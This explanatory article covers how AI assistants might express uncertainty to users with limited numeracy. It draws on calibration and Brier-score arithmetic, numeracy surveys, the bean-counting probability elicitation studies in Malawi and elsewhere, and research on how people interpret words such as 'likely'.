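# How AI assistants can express uncertainty to people with limited numeracy

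## Uncertainty, calibration and numeracy

An AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language) expresses uncertainty when it tells a user how likely an event is, or how likely its own answer is to be right. It can use words ("probably"), numbers ("70%", "7 times out of 10") or a picture, and people who find numbers hard may understand these quite differently. For example, a farmer with maize drying in the open might phone an assistant to ask whether it will rain within three days, and be told that the chance is 70%. Any benefit to the farmer depends on four steps: the model behind the assistant produces an estimate, the assistant turns the estimate into a message, the farmer forms a belief about how likely rain is (the received probability), and the farmer decides whether to move the maize indoors. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*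 (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) organises its review of the field around a similar chain: who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect.

### From the estimate to the decision

The estimate itself may be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors (a measure explained below) of up to 44% among five commercial language models. It also describes a test that the *Columbia Journalism Review* ran in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Those figures describe the models of early 2025, but the problem is general. If an assistant puts the chance of rain at 70% when it is really 40%, presenting the estimate in a different format won't correct it.

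A sound estimate can lose precision when it is communicated. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service use the word "likely" for both a 60% and a 70% chance of rain, so a listener cannot tell which they meant. According to a meteorologist interviewed for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005), Italian journalists turn percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". A message can also leave unclear which event a probability refers to. For example, a farmer told that there is a 70% chance of rain within three days might think the chance is 70% on each day. If each day has the same, independent chance of rain, the forecast means about 33% a day, whereas the farmer's reading implies a 97% chance of rain within the three days.

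People can remember a probability correctly and still misunderstand it. In 2002 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Respondents chose between rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose this answer, compared with a fifth to a third in the European cities, where "30% of the time" was the most common choice. Several people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. People who misread the forecast knew the number but not its reference class, the group of cases that it counts. Those who expected rain for 30% of the time took an uncertain forecast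 to mean that it would certainly rain. A researcher who checked understanding by asking people to repeat the figure would miss these misunderstandings.

The decision depends on the stakes as well as the belief. Suppose moving the maize costs the farmer 20 in labour, and rain would destroy a crop worth 100. Moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20/100, or 20%, so a farmer who hears 50%, 70% or "yes" will move it. If labour is scarce and the move costs 60, the threshold rises to 60%. When the chance of rain is 70%, a farmer who took the message to mean 50% leaves the maize outside and faces an expected loss of 70 to save 60. Misunderstanding does harm only when it moves the belief across the threshold, which may be why the confusion over rain forecasts does so little visible damage. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what probability people would take an umbrella,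 and the average answers ranged only from 50.6% to 55.9% across the three interpretations.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The farmer's 70% chance of rain reflects uncertainty in the weather itself. It rained in about seven of every ten three-day spells that began like this one, and nobody can look up today whether it will rain in this one.

Suppose the farmer then asks whether a certain spray is safe on beans, and the assistant answers yes, with 70% confidence. The spray is either safe or not, so the 70% is the chance that the assistant's answer is right, and its reference class is past answers to similar questions. The chance that an answer is right can equal the chance of an event, since an assistant that replies "yes, it will rain" whenever the chance of rain is 70% will be right seven times in ten. The two still call for different behaviour, because the farmer can find out whether the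 spray is safe by reading the label or asking a neighbour, but can only prepare for both rain and dry weather.

Doubt about a probability is different from the uncertainty that the probability expresses. A model with readings from a nearby weather station and a model that has only the month and the district might both estimate 70%. A new satellite image would barely change the first estimate but could move the second to 40% or 90%. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate this with a tossed and covered coin. The obvious probability of heads is one half, but confidence in that figure depends on what one knows about the coin. A US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time, and a trickster's coin may have two heads. They call uncertainty about the quality of the evidence "indirect" and note that communicators usually express it as a list of caveats or a rating, seldom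 as a number.

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) examined statements of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times* and reported a series of experiments. English speakers tended to say "I am 90% sure" when the doubt lay in their own knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and "there is a 90% chance" when they had randomness in mind (aleatory uncertainty). To listeners, "sure" suggested that the speaker was reasoning about the single case and had a feeling of knowing, while "chance" suggested that the speaker was thinking of relative frequencies. The newspaper sample excluded statements by machines or prediction algorithms, so it is an open question whether users hear the same distinction in an assistant's "I'm 70% sure".

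Much of the research on formats for expressing uncertainty comes from medicine and weather forecasting, where the number is the chance of an event. A chatbot's stated confidence is usually about its own answer, so a format that works for a drug's side effects may not work for the reliability of a reply. Some findings may still carry over, because confidence in an answer can also be expressed as a frequency. Ülkümen and colleagues point out that a person who gives a 90% chance of having answered a question correctly may be judging how often they are right when they feel this confident. An assistant could give the same kind of count if someone has checked how often it is right at a given level of confidence.

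### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated probabilities match how often its statements turn out to be true. Testing it requires many forecasts, which the tester groups by stated probability and compares with what happened. The table shows invented counts for two assistants that each answered 300 questions about rain.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Rain followed, assistant A | Rain followed, assistant B |
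|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Assistant A is calibrated, but Assistant B is overconfident, and a farmer would do better to treat its 90% as 70%. Real counts are rarely as neat as A's. If a perfectly calibrated assistant made a hundred 70% forecasts, rain could follow anywhere from about 61 to 79 of them by chance alone. A tester therefore needs many cases in every row before concluding that an assistant is miscalibrated.

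A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated and observed percentages, weighting each row by its number of forecasts. For B the gaps are 15, 15 and 20 points, which gives about 17 points, or 0.17. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, report the same measure for a model they trained to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Its error fell from 0.11 to 0.06 after they applied a standard correction that maps the model's raw scores onto observed frequencies. These figures are rough because they come from 50 images in ten bins, so each bin held only five images on average.

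A well-calibrated assistant is not necessarily useful. It rained after 190 of A's 300 forecasts, so an assistant that answered "63%" every time would also be calibrated, but its answers would not help anyone make a decision.

### The Brier score and communication error

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Assistant A scores 0.17, and the assistant that always answers 63% scores 0.23. Assistant B scores 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get.

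The same arithmetic gives a yardstick for formats if one scores the belief that a user ends up with instead of the forecast. Let the true chance of rain be p and let a user receive the probability q. With probability p it rains and the squared gap is (1 − q)². Otherwise it stays dry and the squared gap is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

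The term p(1 − p) comes from the weather, and no wording can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the price of the misunderstanding. Averaged over many users, who receive different values of q, it is the communication error, and it splits again:

communication error = (average q − p)² + variance of q.

The first part is squared bias, which measures how far users' average belief is too high or too low. The variance measures how much their beliefs differ from one another. For the farmer's question, p = 0.7 and p(1 − p) = 0.21, which gives the following sums.

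| What users receive | Squared bias | Spread | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Equal thirds receive 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.237 |
| Everyone receives 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everyone hears "yes" (1.0) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |

When users split into thirds, their average belief is exactly right, so the format would look perfectly accurate in a study that reported only averages, even though two in three users are off by 20 percentage points. The last row also covers the farmer who takes 70% to mean "70% of the time", because that farmer is also sure it will rain. This reading does more harm than taking the message to mean that the assistant doesn't know.

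Squaring the gap avoids rewarding exaggeration. If one scored the plain distance between belief and outcome instead, the expected loss at p = 0.7 would be 0.42 for users who correctly received 0.7 and only 0.30 for users who heard "yes". The squared gap also reflects how much errors harm decisions. Suppose farmers have equally valuable crops, and their thresholds for moving them are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A farmer who receives q instead of p decides wrongly only if the threshold falls between the two. Averaged over all these farmers, the extra expected loss is (q − p)²/2 of the crop's value, or 2% if they hear 50% instead of 70%. Real thresholds are not spread evenly, and where most users face the same choice, a tester should look at the errors around their particular threshold.

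Judging formats by communication error also assumes that the assistant's estimate should be believed. If an overconfident assistant means 0.9, the correct probability is 0.7, and wary users mark the message down to 0.7, the communication error is 0.04 even though the users hold the best possible belief. The assistant therefore has to be calibrated before formats are compared, because otherwise the comparison will favor a format that accurately conveys the assistant's mistakes.

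### Measuring numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including fractions, percentages and chances. Researchers mostly measure it with short tests that have right and wrong answers. The scale that Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published in 2001 has eleven questions. One is how many times a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls (500), and another is whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk of a disease. Educated people find most of the questions easy, so the scale doesn't distinguish well between them. The Berlin Numeracy Test of 2012 is harder, with four questions in its full version. A typical question is how often a five-sided die would show an odd number in 50 throws (30).

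Numeracy scores predict who will misunderstand a risk. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes a study in which about a thousand adults in the United States and Germany answered nine questions from the Lipkus scale and an older scale. They then read how many patients had died with and without a drug, and estimated how many deaths to expect among a thousand patients in each case. Even in the easiest version, where the treated and untreated groups were the same size, 56% of low scorers got the drug's benefit wrong, compared with 6% of high scorers.

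On self-rating scales, people rate how good they are with fractions, or at working out the price of a shirt at 25% off. These scales are quick and don't make people feel tested, but they measure confidence as well as skill.

The broadest measurement of numeracy comes from one question in the 2019 World Risk Poll. Gallup interviewers asked more than 150,000 people in 141 countries whether 10% is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world* (Bruine de Bruin and Slovic, 2021) reports that 32% of people in high-income countries answered wrongly or not at all, compared with 58% in upper-middle-income countries, 73% in lower-middle-income countries and 76% in low-income countries. A single question is a crude test. Blind guessing would succeed a third of the time, which makes numeracy look higher than it is, and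 some people who gave no answer may simply not have wanted to. But the question is close to ideal here, because a person who cannot match 10% with 1 out of 10 is unlikely to understand "70%" and "7 out of 10" as the same message.

The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a much finer measure for richer countries, sorting people aged 16 to 65 into six levels. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, which has the latest results, 25% of adults on average are at or below Level 1 in numeracy, from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. The 16.3% at Level 1 can handle common fractions and percentages when the numbers are explicit and little else is on the page. The 8.6% below it can manage elementary whole numbers and one-step problems in pictures or very simple layouts. Many adults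 at Level 1 can therefore probably understand a bare "70%", at least as a number, but probably not a percentage buried in a paragraph of qualifications. It is doubtful that those below Level 1 can understand even the bare percentage.

### Numeracy and other literacies

Low numeracy often goes together with low literacy, the ability to understand and use written text. In the same survey, 26% of adults were at or below Level 1 in literacy. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, the opening chapter of a 2026 report, finds that 31% are at that level in literacy, numeracy or both. Together with the survey's numeracy figure, these percentages imply that about 20% of adults are low in both and only some 5% in numeracy alone. Replacing a number with a careful written explanation will therefore fail most of the people it is supposed to help. Hearing the number over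 the phone spares the farmer from having to read, but he or she still needs numeracy to use "70%".

Graph literacy, the ability to read information from charts and diagrams, is a separate skill from numeracy. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues describe a 13-question test of it that covers line plots, bar charts, pie charts and icon arrays (grids of symbols in which filled symbols show how many cases out of the total are affected). People vary widely in this skill, so a chart is not necessarily easier to understand than numbers.

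AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems can do, where their answers come from and how they fail. It is distinct from numeracy. A trader who works with percentages every day may read "70%" correctly but not know whether the assistant took the figure from a weather service or made up a plausible number. A farmer who doesn't understand percentages may have learned not to trust the phone assistant's rain forecasts after rain soaked several harvests.

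## Bead counting as a way to ask people for probabilities

Development economists wanted to know how likely villagers thought a drought, an illness or a good harvest was, because people plan around such beliefs. But a question about the "percent chance" means little to someone who never learned percentages. One solution was bead counting, in which people show a probability by setting aside some of a fixed number of beans, beads or stones. This is a form of elicitation, a procedure for getting people to state their own beliefs as probabilities. An assistant that tells a farmer the chance of rain has the opposite task, so the success of bead counting in elicitation is only indirect evidence that it would help people understand probabilities they are told.

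### Ten beans and a plate

*Subjective expectations in the context of HIV/AIDS in Malawi* (Delavande and Kohler, 2009) describes the first large survey of this kind in a developing country. Delavande and Kohler added a set of bean questions to the 2006 round of a long-running study of HIV and family life in rural Malawi. An earlier working paper with the same title (Delavande and Kohler, 2007) reports that 3,238 people answered the first question. The published analysis leaves out those whose sex was missing from the data, which leaves 3,172 people. A fifth of them had no schooling, and another 65% had only been to primary school.

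The interviewer put a cup and a plate side by side, checked that the cup held ten beans, and read an explanation aloud while moving beans onto the plate to illustrate it. Each bean stood for one chance in ten. An empty plate meant the respondent was sure the event would not happen, and ten beans meant they were sure it would. One or two beans meant "not likely" but still possible, and five meant the event was as likely to happen as not. The interviewer then gave an example from Bawo, a local strategy board game. Putting down seven beans for a win meant expecting to win seven games out of ten on average over a long run of play. The example gave the count a reference class, which many city dwellers lacked when they misread "a 30% chance of rain".

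Respondents practised by showing how likely they were to beat the interviewer at Bawo. They then judged the chance that a baby born in their community that month would die within a year, and the chance that they would go to the market within two days. The interviewer left the beans for the two-day answer on the plate and asked about going to the market within two weeks. If a respondent answered any of these opening questions with zero or ten beans, the interviewer asked whether they were sure and recorded only the final answer. Later questions covered food shortages, money from relatives, HIV, condoms and the respondent's own death.

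Very few people declined to answer. Non-response ranged from 0.4% to 1.3% on the questions about daily life and HIV and reached about 2% on the questions about death. By comparison, Delavande and Kohler cite a survey in Colombia in which a quarter of respondents did not answer questions about their future income.

### The market check

The two market questions test whether people grasp a basic rule of probability. Anyone who goes to the market within two days has also gone within two weeks, so the chance for two weeks cannot be smaller. Researchers call such events nested. Only 19 of about 3,220 respondents (0.6%) put down fewer beans for the longer period.

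The interviewers also corrected people. If a respondent added no beans for the two-week question, the interviewer explained that more time gives more chances to go and asked again. The questionnaire has separate lines for the first and corrected answers. Delavande and Kohler do not state which of these the 0.6% refers to, but their table suggests it is the first. It shows 186 people (5.8%) with the same number of beans for both periods. The interviewer should have asked all of these people to add beans, so few of them would still have the same number if the table used corrected answers.

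Even as a count of first answers, 0.6% suggests a firmer grasp of probability than the check can establish. People who picked both numbers at random would break the rule 45% of the time, so the respondents were clearly not guessing blindly. But the beans for two days were still on the plate, so a respondent could break the rule only by taking some away. Someone with no idea of chance who thought "more days, more beans" would have passed.

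Respondents gave higher probabilities for longer periods but did not raise them enough, which matters for an assistant that gives one forecast for tomorrow and another for the week. The median respondent had made four trips to the market in the past month, or about one a week. Delavande and Kohler reason that, with five market days a week, this implies a 40% chance of going within two days, and the median answer was four beans. For a two-week period, the median answer was seven beans, but a person who goes every week is certain to go in that time. Even if the trips came at random at a rate of four a month, the chance would be about 85%.

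After each interview, the interviewers rated how well the respondent had understood the idea of chance. They judged that 34% had understood it fully, 35% mostly, 30% "after a while" and about 1% never quite. These ratings are subjective, and the interviewers were partly grading their own explanations. Still, the ratings suggest that the opening script was not enough for almost a third of respondents.

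### What the answers tracked

Answers varied with people's circumstances, as they should if the beans measure beliefs. Respondents who had gone to the market at least ten times in the past month put down 2.4 more beans for going in the next two weeks than those who had gone twice or less. People with little land or no savings saw a food shortage as more likely than others. The expected risk of a shortage was lowest in the north and highest in the south, matching the severity of the 2005 drought in each region.

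People's answers also depended on the question. Land and savings made no difference to their expectations of winning at Bawo. Men, who play the game more, gave themselves a 62% chance of winning on average, while women gave themselves 44%. There was almost no correlation between the number of beans a person put down for winning at Bawo and the number they put down for a food shortage, so respondents were not just putting down many beans, or few, for every question.

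The bean counts also showed differences between people who gave the same verbal answer. The survey asked people to describe their chance of having HIV as none, low, medium or high, and separately to show it in beans. Among those who said "low", 11% put down no beans, 27% one, 26% two, 18% three and 7% five.

None of this shows that the probabilities were correct. For some questions, Delavande and Kohler could compare the answers with official estimates.

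| Event | Median answer | Average answer | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local baby dies before its first birthday | 20% | 25% | about 10% |
| The respondent dies within five years | 37% | 39% | 10–11% |
| The respondent dies within ten years | 54% | 58% | 20–23% |

Delavande and Kohler consider the beliefs about infant mortality fairly accurate, which describes the most common answer better than the typical respondent's. The most common answer was one bean, the closest that ten beans can come to the official 98 deaths per 1,000 births, and respondents' answers followed regional differences. But the median was twice the official rate, and a quarter of respondents put the risk above 43%.

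Respondents' beliefs about their own survival were much further off. The median answer for death within five years was more than three times the life-table figure for men and four times for women. Among respondents under 20, the true risk was about 1.8% and the median answer about 30%. Delavande and Kohler suggest that people had overreacted to the rise in adult deaths from AIDS. They also note that American teenagers surveyed without beans overestimated their own risk of death by an even larger factor.

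The format may have added to the error. Under the script, an empty plate meant the respondent was sure the event would not happen, and few people would say they were sure to survive. A cautious respondent would therefore put down at least one bean for death within a year. The interviewer then left the beans on the plate and asked respondents to add more for death within five years, and again for ten. Respondents could add none, but someone who added one bean each time would reach 30% for ten years without thinking about the figure. This can't be the whole explanation, since the average ten-year answer was almost twice that.

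### Stones, rulers and the experiment in India

Bead counting was used in Africa before the Malawi survey. Delavande and Kohler recount that Luseno and colleagues in 2003 and Lybbert and colleagues in 2007 reported on household heads in Kenya and Ethiopia who sorted twelve stones into three piles, for above-normal, normal and below-normal rain in the coming season. Sorting makes the probabilities add up to one because every stone has to go in a pile. Twelve divides evenly by three, so a herder with no opinion could put four stones in each pile, and a pile of six showed at a glance which outcome he thought more likely.

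In Colombia, interviewers used a ruler marked from 0 to 100, and respondents pointed to their answer. Attanasio (2009), in *Expectations and Perceptions in Developing Countries*, describes a stricter check on this method than the market question. Respondents named the lowest and highest income they expected, and the interviewer worked out the midpoint. A random half of the sample then gave the chance that their income would fall above the midpoint, and the other half gave the chance that it would fall below. Each person answered only one of these questions, so nobody could adjust one answer to make the two add up to 100%. The averages were 48% and 59%, which add up to 107%.

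After the researchers dropped everyone who had answered 0 or 100%, the sum fell to 102%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. Those answers are contradictory, because a person who has just named a highest possible income can't also rule out the upper half of the range. But 280 of the 1,813 respondents, about 15%, gave them. Compared with the 0.6% in Malawi, this suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how demanding the check is and how much help respondents get. Attanasio concludes that no single method works everywhere and that researchers need to pilot several versions in each place.

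Interviewers can also use beans to ask about a quantity, such as next season's income. The interviewer draws intervals on a sheet of paper, and the respondent spreads the beans over them. The researcher has to choose how many beans to hand out, whether to fix the range of values in advance or base it on the lowest and highest values the respondent names, and in what order to ask. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011), in *Eliciting probabilistic expectations with visual aids in developing countries*, varied all three in an experiment in India. These changes had very little effect on the answers, though accuracy improved when people had more beans to place and when the researchers fixed the range in advance and divided it into more intervals.

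For an assistant, the more useful finding is that answers did not vary much with the number of beans. If they had, designers would have reason to worry that "7 out of 10" and "14 out of 20" lead to different beliefs. The gain from extra beans shows that respondents could use finer steps than tenths, but listeners may not benefit from them, because keeping "13 out of 20" in mind after a phone call is harder than placing twenty beans on a sheet.

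The same three economists also reviewed the surveys that had tried such questions. Their *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) finds that people in developing countries could generally understand and answer the questions, that the time needed was not prohibitive, and that the answers helped to predict what people later did. Some researchers had decided against asking on the grounds that poor and illiterate people do not understand probability, the questions take too long, and the answers add little. A later review, *Probabilistic expectations in developing countries* (2014), also finds that it is feasible to ask people for probabilities where literacy is low. Delavande helped to design the Malawi method, so the 2011 review is not an independent assessment of it, but the evidence that answers predict behaviour comes from several countries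 and research teams.

### How sure people are of their own probability

Someone who puts five beans on a plate may have carefully judged the chance to be even, or may have no idea. The covered coin illustrated the same doubt about a probability. An interviewer cannot detect this doubt from the beans alone but can ask a further question.

Kerwin and Pandey (2025), in *Navigating Ambiguity*, use data from a 2012 experiment with 1,292 adults in southern Malawi, who had about six years of schooling on average. Interviewers asked for counts without using beans. For example, they asked how many of 100 women without HIV would have it after a year if each had an infected partner and used no condoms. They then asked for the lowest and highest the number could be. When respondents answered 50, interviewers asked whether they really meant 50 or were just unsure, and those who were unsure gave a best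 guess.

The average answer to the question about 100 people was 90, while the true figure is about 10. Yet 76.8% of respondents gave no range around their number. Among those who did, the range was 21 percentage points wide on average. Education and numeracy scores had little relation to the width. Kerwin and Pandey suggest that Malawians had become set in their beliefs about HIV because they had lived with the disease for decades.

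This experiment is the most relevant of these studies to an assistant because it also gave people information. At the end of the first interview, the interviewer used a script and visual aids to tell half of the respondents about a study of 100 couples in Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other did not. After a year of regular unprotected sex, 10 of the uninfected partners had caught it. When the researchers returned one to four months later, the information had lowered the average belief by about 35 percentage points.

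That is a large effect for a single conversation, but it closed less than half of the gap. A drop of 35 points from 90% leaves an average belief of about 55%, when the message was 10%. The squared bias in the communication error would be about 0.45², or 0.20, more than twice the error when everyone hears "yes" to a 70% chance of rain. Some people may have misunderstood or forgotten the count, and others may have understood it but not believed that it applied to them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

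Kerwin and Pandey's main model treats people as weighing new cases against old ones. If a person's prior belief has the weight of m earlier cases, then news of 100 couples with a 10% infection rate should move a belief of 90% to

(0.9m + 0.1 × 100) / (m + 100).

Setting this equal to 55% gives an m of about 130. On average, respondents behaved as if they had already seen 130 couples of their own, nearly all infected within the year. The model predicts that people with wider ranges will move further, because their prior belief weighs less. They did, by an extra 2.5 points for every 10 points of width.

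The same estimate shows a weakness in the range question. It implies that people who gave no range changed their beliefs by about 34 points, almost as much as everyone else, although under the model a person with no doubt should not change their belief. Many people who gave a single number were evidently less certain than they appeared. An assistant that asked users how sure they were to decide how much to explain could be misled in the same way. The information also left people who had started with very high beliefs with wider ranges than before. None of Kerwin and Pandey's models predicts this, but a surprising number understandably makes people less sure of what they know.

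### The limits of ten beans

With ten beans, people can answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. Delavande and Kohler assume that people choose the nearest number of beans, so an empty plate means a chance below 5% and one bean means 5 to 15%. This rounding loses little in the middle of the scale. It is off by at most 5 points, and its average squared error is about 0.0008, compared with 0.027 for the users in the rain example whose beliefs were spread between 50%, 70% and 90%.

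For rare events the loss is serious. An assistant can show a 3% chance only as an empty plate, which according to the script means that the event will not happen, or as one bean, which more than triples the risk. Suppose a vaccination costs a farmer 1 and protects a cow worth 50 from a disease that would kill it. The vaccination is worth paying for whenever the risk exceeds 2%, so a farmer who sees an empty plate instead of 3% would wrongly skip it. The communication error is only 0.03², or 0.0009, so a tester who relied on that measure alone would miss the problem. For small risks an assistant needs a larger total, such as 3 out of 100, but people can't count that many beans at a glance.

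Answers also cluster at zero, five and ten. According to Delavande and Kohler's 2007 working paper, these numbers made up 46% of answers about Bawo and 39% of answers about dying within ten years. Low schooling is not obviously the cause, since half of Americans aged 64 and 65 gave one of the same three answers when they rated their chance of living to 75 from zero to ten.

Five is the most troublesome of these numbers because people often choose it to mean "I don't know". When asked about infant mortality, 7.3% of respondents chose four beans, 17.6% chose five and 2.8% chose six. If the answers had declined smoothly, about 5% would have chosen five, so perhaps one respondent in eight used it to express ignorance. Removing them would lower the average estimate from 25% to about 21%, still twice the official rate. A simple remedy is the follow-up question that Kerwin and Pandey's interviewers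 asked people who answered 50, which an assistant could also ask.

Finally, an interviewer guided respondents through the method, demonstrating the scale, answering questions, querying extreme answers and correcting mistakes. Of the respondents, 30% took a while to understand the idea. The interviewer's presence can also distort answers. People who had partners outside marriage gave an average chance of 67% that they would use a condom the next time, but 62% of those who described their most recent such partner had never used one with that person. Delavande and Kohler think that respondents may have wanted to give an acceptable answer, or may have meant what they said and failed to follow through.

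### From asking to telling

The studies show that people with little schooling can express a chance as a count. An assistant needs them to do the reverse and form the right belief from someone else's count. People could have the first skill without the second. Suppose that villagers who privately think a chance is 10% put down three beans, those who think it is 30% put down five, and those who think it is higher put down still more. Their answers would keep nested events in the right order, rise with trips to the market and fall with the amount of land a family owns, as in Malawi. But if an assistant then showed these villagers three beans to mean 30%, they would think the chance was 10%.

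Most of the checks in Malawi concern order and differences, so they can't rule this out. The comparisons with official estimates do test the level, but their results are ambiguous in a different way. When a young man puts down three beans for dying within five years, he may believe that his risk is 30%, or he may believe that it is small and use three beans to say so. The Colombian check is some evidence against people inflating all chances in the same way, because the two halves would then add up to well over 100%, and apart from the self-contradictory answers they did not. The check would not detect a tendency to pull every answer towards the middle, because overstated low chances and understated high ones would cancel out.

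People may also interpret a message in their own way. Someone who puts down five beans for "I don't know" may take "5 out of 10" to mean that the assistant doesn't know, when it has good evidence that the chance is even. Someone shown seven beans for rain could still think it will rain 70% of the time. An assistant's message has a correct interpretation, but bean surveys seldom expose misreadings like these because the interviewer assures respondents that there is no right or wrong answer.

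Trust does not matter when people are asked for a probability, since they are reporting what they already believe, but it may matter as much as understanding when they are given one. Respondents in Kerwin and Pandey's experiment heard a concrete count from a person who sat with them and showed them pictures, yet their beliefs moved less than half of the way to it. An anonymous voice on the phone might do worse, or it might do better on a subject like tomorrow's rain, where people's prior beliefs are probably weaker than those about HIV. The elicitation studies do not settle this, because none of them had a machine give anyone a probability.

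Some features of the procedure are still worth copying, and the best supported is a small fixed total. Respondents in Malawi learned one scale and used it to answer questions about board games, hunger and death, with hardly any refusals. If an assistant always counted out of ten, users would not have to compare "3 out of 4" with "7 out of 10", although it would need an exception for rare events.

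An assistant could also easily adapt the practice question by giving it a correct answer. The question about Bawo had none, so it let people rehearse the format without showing whether they had understood it. An assistant could ask, "If I say 7 out of 10 for rain on ten different days, on about how many of those days will it stay dry?" A user who answers "three" has understood both the number and what it counts. Anyone who answers "none" needs an explanation before relying on a forecast. This question could replace part of the interviewer's work, though it would take time and might feel like a test.

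When someone put seven beans on the plate for rain, the three still visible in the cup were a reminder that it might stay dry. An assistant could do the same by saying "7 out of 10 times it rains, and 3 out of 10 times it stays dry", or by showing an icon array on a screen. This could plausibly help, but the Malawi survey did not compare people who could see the cup with people who could not, so the effect of seeing the remaining beans is unknown. The effect of leaving beans on the plate between questions is also unknown. An assistant could imitate that by repeating its forecast for tomorrow before giving the one for the week.

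It is less clear whether a count works for an assistant's confidence in its own answer. One of the Malawi questions is similar, because whether a person has HIV now is already a fact, like whether a spray is safe on beans. People answered it as readily as the questions about future events, and their average of 12% was roughly twice the share who tested positive. So villagers could use beans to express doubt about a settled fact. But the script had only taught them to think of repeated games, and nobody checked what they thought the ten cases were. For the spray, the ten cases would be past answers to similar questions, which are harder to picture than ten games of Bawo.

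The beans are the hardest part of the method to replace over the phone. Respondents could touch them, move them and change their minds before the interviewer wrote anything down, whereas a farmer on a call only hears the words "seven out of ten" and has nothing to look at afterwards. These studies do not separate the benefit of counting from that of having physical objects to count. Researchers could do so by giving some listeners ten beans to set out as the assistant speaks, and others only the spoken count.

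## Words such as "likely" and "probably"

In the Malawi survey, people who called their chance of having HIV "low" put down anywhere from zero to five beans. All verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases for a chance, are imprecise in this way. When an assistant says "likely", the listener has to guess what chance the assistant means.

### From a word to a number

Researchers usually ask people for the lowest, highest and best number that a phrase could stand for. In a more detailed method, people rate how well each of a series of probabilities fits the phrase, which produces a curve with a peak and a width. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review by Dhami and Mandel (2022), reports that these curves are wide even for a single person. For some physicians, "possible" covered 63 percentage points.

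*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools the results of earlier studies into a table of 115 English phrases. These are some of the averages.

| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% |
| Very likely | 85% |
| Probable | 68% |
| Likely | 66% |
| Possible | 46% |
| Maybe | 45% |
| Doubtful | 25% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

Individual readings of these words vary widely, although the averages are orderly. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, what such words meant in US intelligence reports. The average reading of "likely" was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. For "unlikely" it was 29%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Some of these volunteers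 saw the official range beside the word, so people probably interpret the word less consistently when it appears alone.

These figures give a rough estimate of the communication error. If an assistant says "likely" and means 70%, the error is 0.03² + 0.13², or about 0.018, more than twenty times the average rounding error of ten beans. If it says "unlikely" and means 20%, the error is about 0.05, which is larger than the error if everyone heard 50% when the assistant meant 70%. Most of the error in both cases comes from differences between listeners, so choosing a word whose average reading is closer to the intended probability would not help much. If readings of "likely" follow a bell curve, about one person in six takes it to mean less than 60%. A farmer who reads it that way and needs a 60% chance of rain to justify moving the maize would leave the crop outside after hearing that rain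 is likely.

Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One of them took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. People who use the warnings gave interpretations ranging from below 10% to 100%.

### Context, severity and direction

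The forecasters' low numbers may make sense, because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for anyone about to cross the slope. People adjust the meaning of a word to the event it describes. They read the same word as a higher chance when the event is common, so "likely" rain may sound more certain in the wet season than in the dry one.

The severity of an event can also change how people interpret these words. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people soften bad news out of politeness, and listeners correct for it. A farmer might make the same correction when an assistant says that a fatal cattle disease is "possible", even if the assistant softened nothing. But Dhami and Mandel report that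 when speakers do soften bad news, listeners may end up judging severe events less probable than mild ones.

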